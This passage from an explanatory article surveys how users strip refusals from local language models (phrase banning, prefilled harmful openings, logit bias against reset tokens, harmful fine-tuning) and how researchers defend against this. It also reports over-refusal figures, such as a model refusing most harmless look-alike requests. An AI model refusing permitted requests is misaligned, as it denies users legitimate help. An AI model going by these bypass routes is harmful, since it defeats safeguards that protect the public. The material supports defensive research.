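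These are small models that the researchers retrained, and few released models would refuse to do arithmetic. Llama-2-7B-Chat, as released, refused only 0.2% of the maths problems. But it refused 56% of a set of harmless requests designed to mirror harmful ones, which supports the complaint that ordinary safety training makes models refuse legitimate questions. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by phrase matching, which they list as a limitation. This method would miss evasive answers, but a refusal phrase in response to a maths problem is hard to explain as anything but a refusal.

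Users may also object to the tone of refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, and around 40% of those concerning suicide and self-harm presented the user's request as wrong. The researchers argue that this could deepen the distress of someone who already feels ashamed, but they did not test how users react.

A phrase ban is a poor remedy for mistaken refusals because the software doesn't assess the request, so it treats mistaken and warranted refusals alike. In the same study, 23% of refusals gave no reason, so their wording would fit a maths problem as well as a request for help with a crime. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests a model wrongly refused still resembled other harmless requests internally, which suggests that the model often contains information that could identify mistaken refusals, but a phrase ban doesn't use it.

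Users can reply that they know which of their requests are harmless and can turn on the ban only for those. This is a good reply from an honest user with a clear case. It is less convincing if the ban is always on, because some refusals protect the user. For example, a model might decline because it lacks the information to answer, and if it can't admit this in its usual way, it could make something up. The user's knowledge also doesn't help a developer who releases a model to everyone, including people whose requests are harmful.

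## Defences and what they can do when the user controls decoding

A developer who expects users to suppress refusals can change the decoding software, the model's weights or the training data. People who run the model on their own computers can leave any safeguard out of the software. To change the weights, they have to retrain the model, and if the training data never contained some information, they have to find it elsewhere.

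### Training a model to return to refusing

Ordinary safety training shows a model a harmful request followed by a refusal. Qi and colleagues put the beginning of a harmful answer between the two, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. They call these safety recovery examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of them, mixed with harmless requests, to minimize the average of

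0.2 × [−ln π(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 × [−ln π(y | x′)]

In the first term, *x* is the harmful request, h_≤k the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer and *r* the refusal. Half the time *k* is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Training does not reward the model for predicting the harmful tokens, so it does not learn to write them. The second term pairs harmless requests *x′* with the answers *y* that the model gave before this training, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

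The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that received a harmful answer under different attacks.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Decoding settings varied | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model slightly less useful. In a standard comparison, a judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and preferred the retrained model's answers to them 49.5% of the time.

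The last row is the most relevant to phrase banning because, like a ban, varying the temperature and truncation settings leads the sampler away from the usual refusal without writing any of the answer for the model. In the earlier invented example, the model had a 3.3% chance of starting to comply under a ban, and 80% of those starts led to a harmful answer. If recovery training cut the 80% to 5%, the overall chance of a harmful answer would fall from 2.7% to less than 0.2%.

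Phrase banning scans the whole response, so if a model begins a harmful answer and then switches to its usual refusal sentence, the software would delete that sentence too. The model would then have to refuse in other words, with the start of the harmful answer already in the text. Qi and colleagues did not test this combination, so their 11.3% is not an estimate for phrase banning.

People who have the weights can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The version with recovery training was more resistant in several fine-tuning tests but remained vulnerable. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that penalizes changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. With 100 harmful examples, it kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary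 fine-tuning. This can protect a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company chooses the objective, but someone fine-tuning the model on their own computer can use the ordinary objective instead.

### How deep the newer training reaches

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later tested recovery training against much longer harmful openings. They fixed up to the first 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether the model refused within the next 50. After 500 tokens, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four test sets, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic that the researchers regard as deeply aligned, fell below 25% after only 100 tokens. They conclude that deeper training moves the point of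 failure further into the response without removing it.

The test detected refusals by phrase matching, so a model that steered back to harmless content without a refusal phrase counted as a failure. The test is also much harsher than a phrase ban, which supplies no harmful text. A model could fail it and still refuse reliably when only its usual refusal opening is banned.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a newer training method for Qwen-3-8B. An attack using a fixed harmful opening succeeded on 44.5% of 384 requests, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for earlier methods of preserving safety. The number of safe responses in which the model reasoned explicitly about safety rose from 9 to 196. But the attack succeeded 47.4% of the time on the uncompromised model, so most of the improvement came from avoiding damage that the other methods allowed.

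### Models that discard their own unsafe text

A model can also learn to delete a bad start and begin again. This works like phrase banning, but it serves the opposite purpose and the model decides when to go back. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset token to the vocabularies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only what follows it. The abandoned start stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

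The training had two stages. In the first, the researchers used a safety classifier to find where an unsafe answer became recognizably unsafe, cut the answer off there, and trained the model to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. In the second, they trained the model on ranked pairs of responses. An unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer ranked above the full unsafe answer, and a safe answer ranked above one in which the model abandoned a safe beginning and wrote something unsafe.

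The second training stage had most of the effect. On 1,033 harmful requests, Llama used the reset token 0.2% of the time after the first stage and 49.9% after the second. It gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model with the same training but no reset token. Since so few answers were unsafe even without resets, many of the resets must have discarded harmless text. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word that wasn't discarded. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

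The gains were larger under attack. When answers were forced to begin with a fixed complying opening, the share that were unsafe fell from 85.0% to 2.6% for Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% for Gemma. When the researchers drew ten answers to each request, the ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the backtracking version. An attack that searches for long, human-sounding prompts still succeeded 37% of the time.

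All of these results assume that a company runs the model and protects the reset token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume an attacker who can study the weights but cannot write the token in a prompt or change its probability with a logit bias. A local user can do both, and token banning is an ordinary feature of local software. The researchers did test a logit bias, but to see whether fewer resets would make the model faster. A bias of −20, which divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million, roughly doubled the share of unsafe answers.

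Twice 1.5% is still below 5.2%, so part of the benefit seems to come from the training itself and would remain if the token were suppressed. But that test used plain requests. Under the prefilling attack, Llama reset 98.9% of the time, so its low rate of unsafe answers probably depended much more on the token. The researchers did not repeat the attack with the token suppressed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) refines the design. Starting over is wasteful when the problem appears late in a long answer, so the model instead produces one token indicating the kind of violation and another indicating how far to go back. The software still has to delete the text, so a local program without that function would leave the unsafe passage on the screen, followed by the correction.

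### Safeguards in the decoding software

Howard and colleagues proposed refusal-gated decoding in 2026 after measuring how high temperatures erode refusals. The method does not change the model's weights. The software first generates a trial response, always taking the most probable token. After each token, it compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the trial no longer matches any of them, the software discards it and samples a response at the temperature the user chose. If the trial continues to match, the software finishes it and returns it as the answer.

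At a temperature of 2, the method raised the average share of refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. With ten attempts per request, between 1.5% and 11.9% of refused requests still got at least one coherent non-refusal, compared with at least 14.5% without the method. Most trials end after a few tokens, so the method added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for requests the model answers. Writing out every trial in full would have nearly doubled that time. In a variant, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity at the end of the request and often makes the trial unnecessary, which reduced the added time to 0.5% or less.

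Like the phrase matching that researchers use to score jailbreaks, the list of openings misses some refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the software missed about 20% of them. When it sampled new responses to those requests, the model still refused most of them, so only 4.3% of all refusals were lost. The method can't add a refusal that the model would not have made, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with warranted ones.

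Zhang, Estornell and colleagues designed a check that works later in the response. Chat software marks the start of each model turn with a few special tokens, and during safety training refusals come directly after them. They found that inserting these tokens in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if it were starting a new turn. Their software therefore copies the unfinished response at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, inserts the special tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses in the copy, the software stops the original response. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens.

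A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens, without waiting for the model to write anything. It stopped nearly all harmful responses in the open models at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. It also worked for a DeepSeek model that seldom refused in words when the researchers inserted the tokens. These results agree with the evidence that models can represent content as harmful while they are writing it. Because the check does not depend on any refusal phrase, banning phrases would not disable it.

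### Who runs the software

These checks protect a model only while the software runs them. A company that hosts a model can enforce them, add filters on requests and answers, and repair a safeguard after release. Local users can avoid a classifier by not installing it.

Whether these defences can be enforced depends on who controls decoding, not on whether the weights are public. A business that runs an open-weight model on its website controls decoding for its customers, so it can use refusal-gated decoding, a protected reset token and any other check. Some people who run models at home may also want such safeguards. Howard and colleagues had in mind users who like the variety of a high temperature but want the model to keep refusing what it would normally refuse. The safeguard is still useful to these users even though they could switch it off.

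Hosting a model is also an incomplete defence, because companies offer customers some of the same controls. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let customers prefill Claude's responses. To get long harmful answers for their tests, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it complied with every request in their four test sets. But a host can later withdraw these controls, which a developer cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

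### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

All the defences so far try to stop a model from using information stored in its weights. If the model never learned the relevant facts, removing its refusal does not reveal them. The model can only guess, because no phrase ban or other sampler can supply information missing from the weights.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model,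 Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to the announcement on Kimi's website, so cuts to the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A filter can remove descriptions of attacks, but a model that understands code well may work out many of those attacks itself.

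Filtering works better when it targets specific facts and starts at the beginning of training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained from scratch several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their data was filtered. The filters targeted biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for information about biological weapons. A keyword search let more than 90% of documents through and flagged the rest. The strictest version removed every flagged document. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged safe. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

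When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on the target questions. Their general abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas users can undo earlier safeguards in a few hundred steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful topics, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

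The researchers do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. The models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and the tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to a large model that can plan and use tools.

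A filtered model can still use information supplied by a user. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on the target questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers note that anyone who can find the right passage may have little need of the model. They also suggest that a host could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The developer of a local model cannot tell trusted users from others.

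Filtering also does little to prevent harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models trained on data with toxic text filtered out, which were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained without filtering. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as producing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model needs no rare facts to write a threatening letter, so protection against such requests still depends on the local model refusing them.
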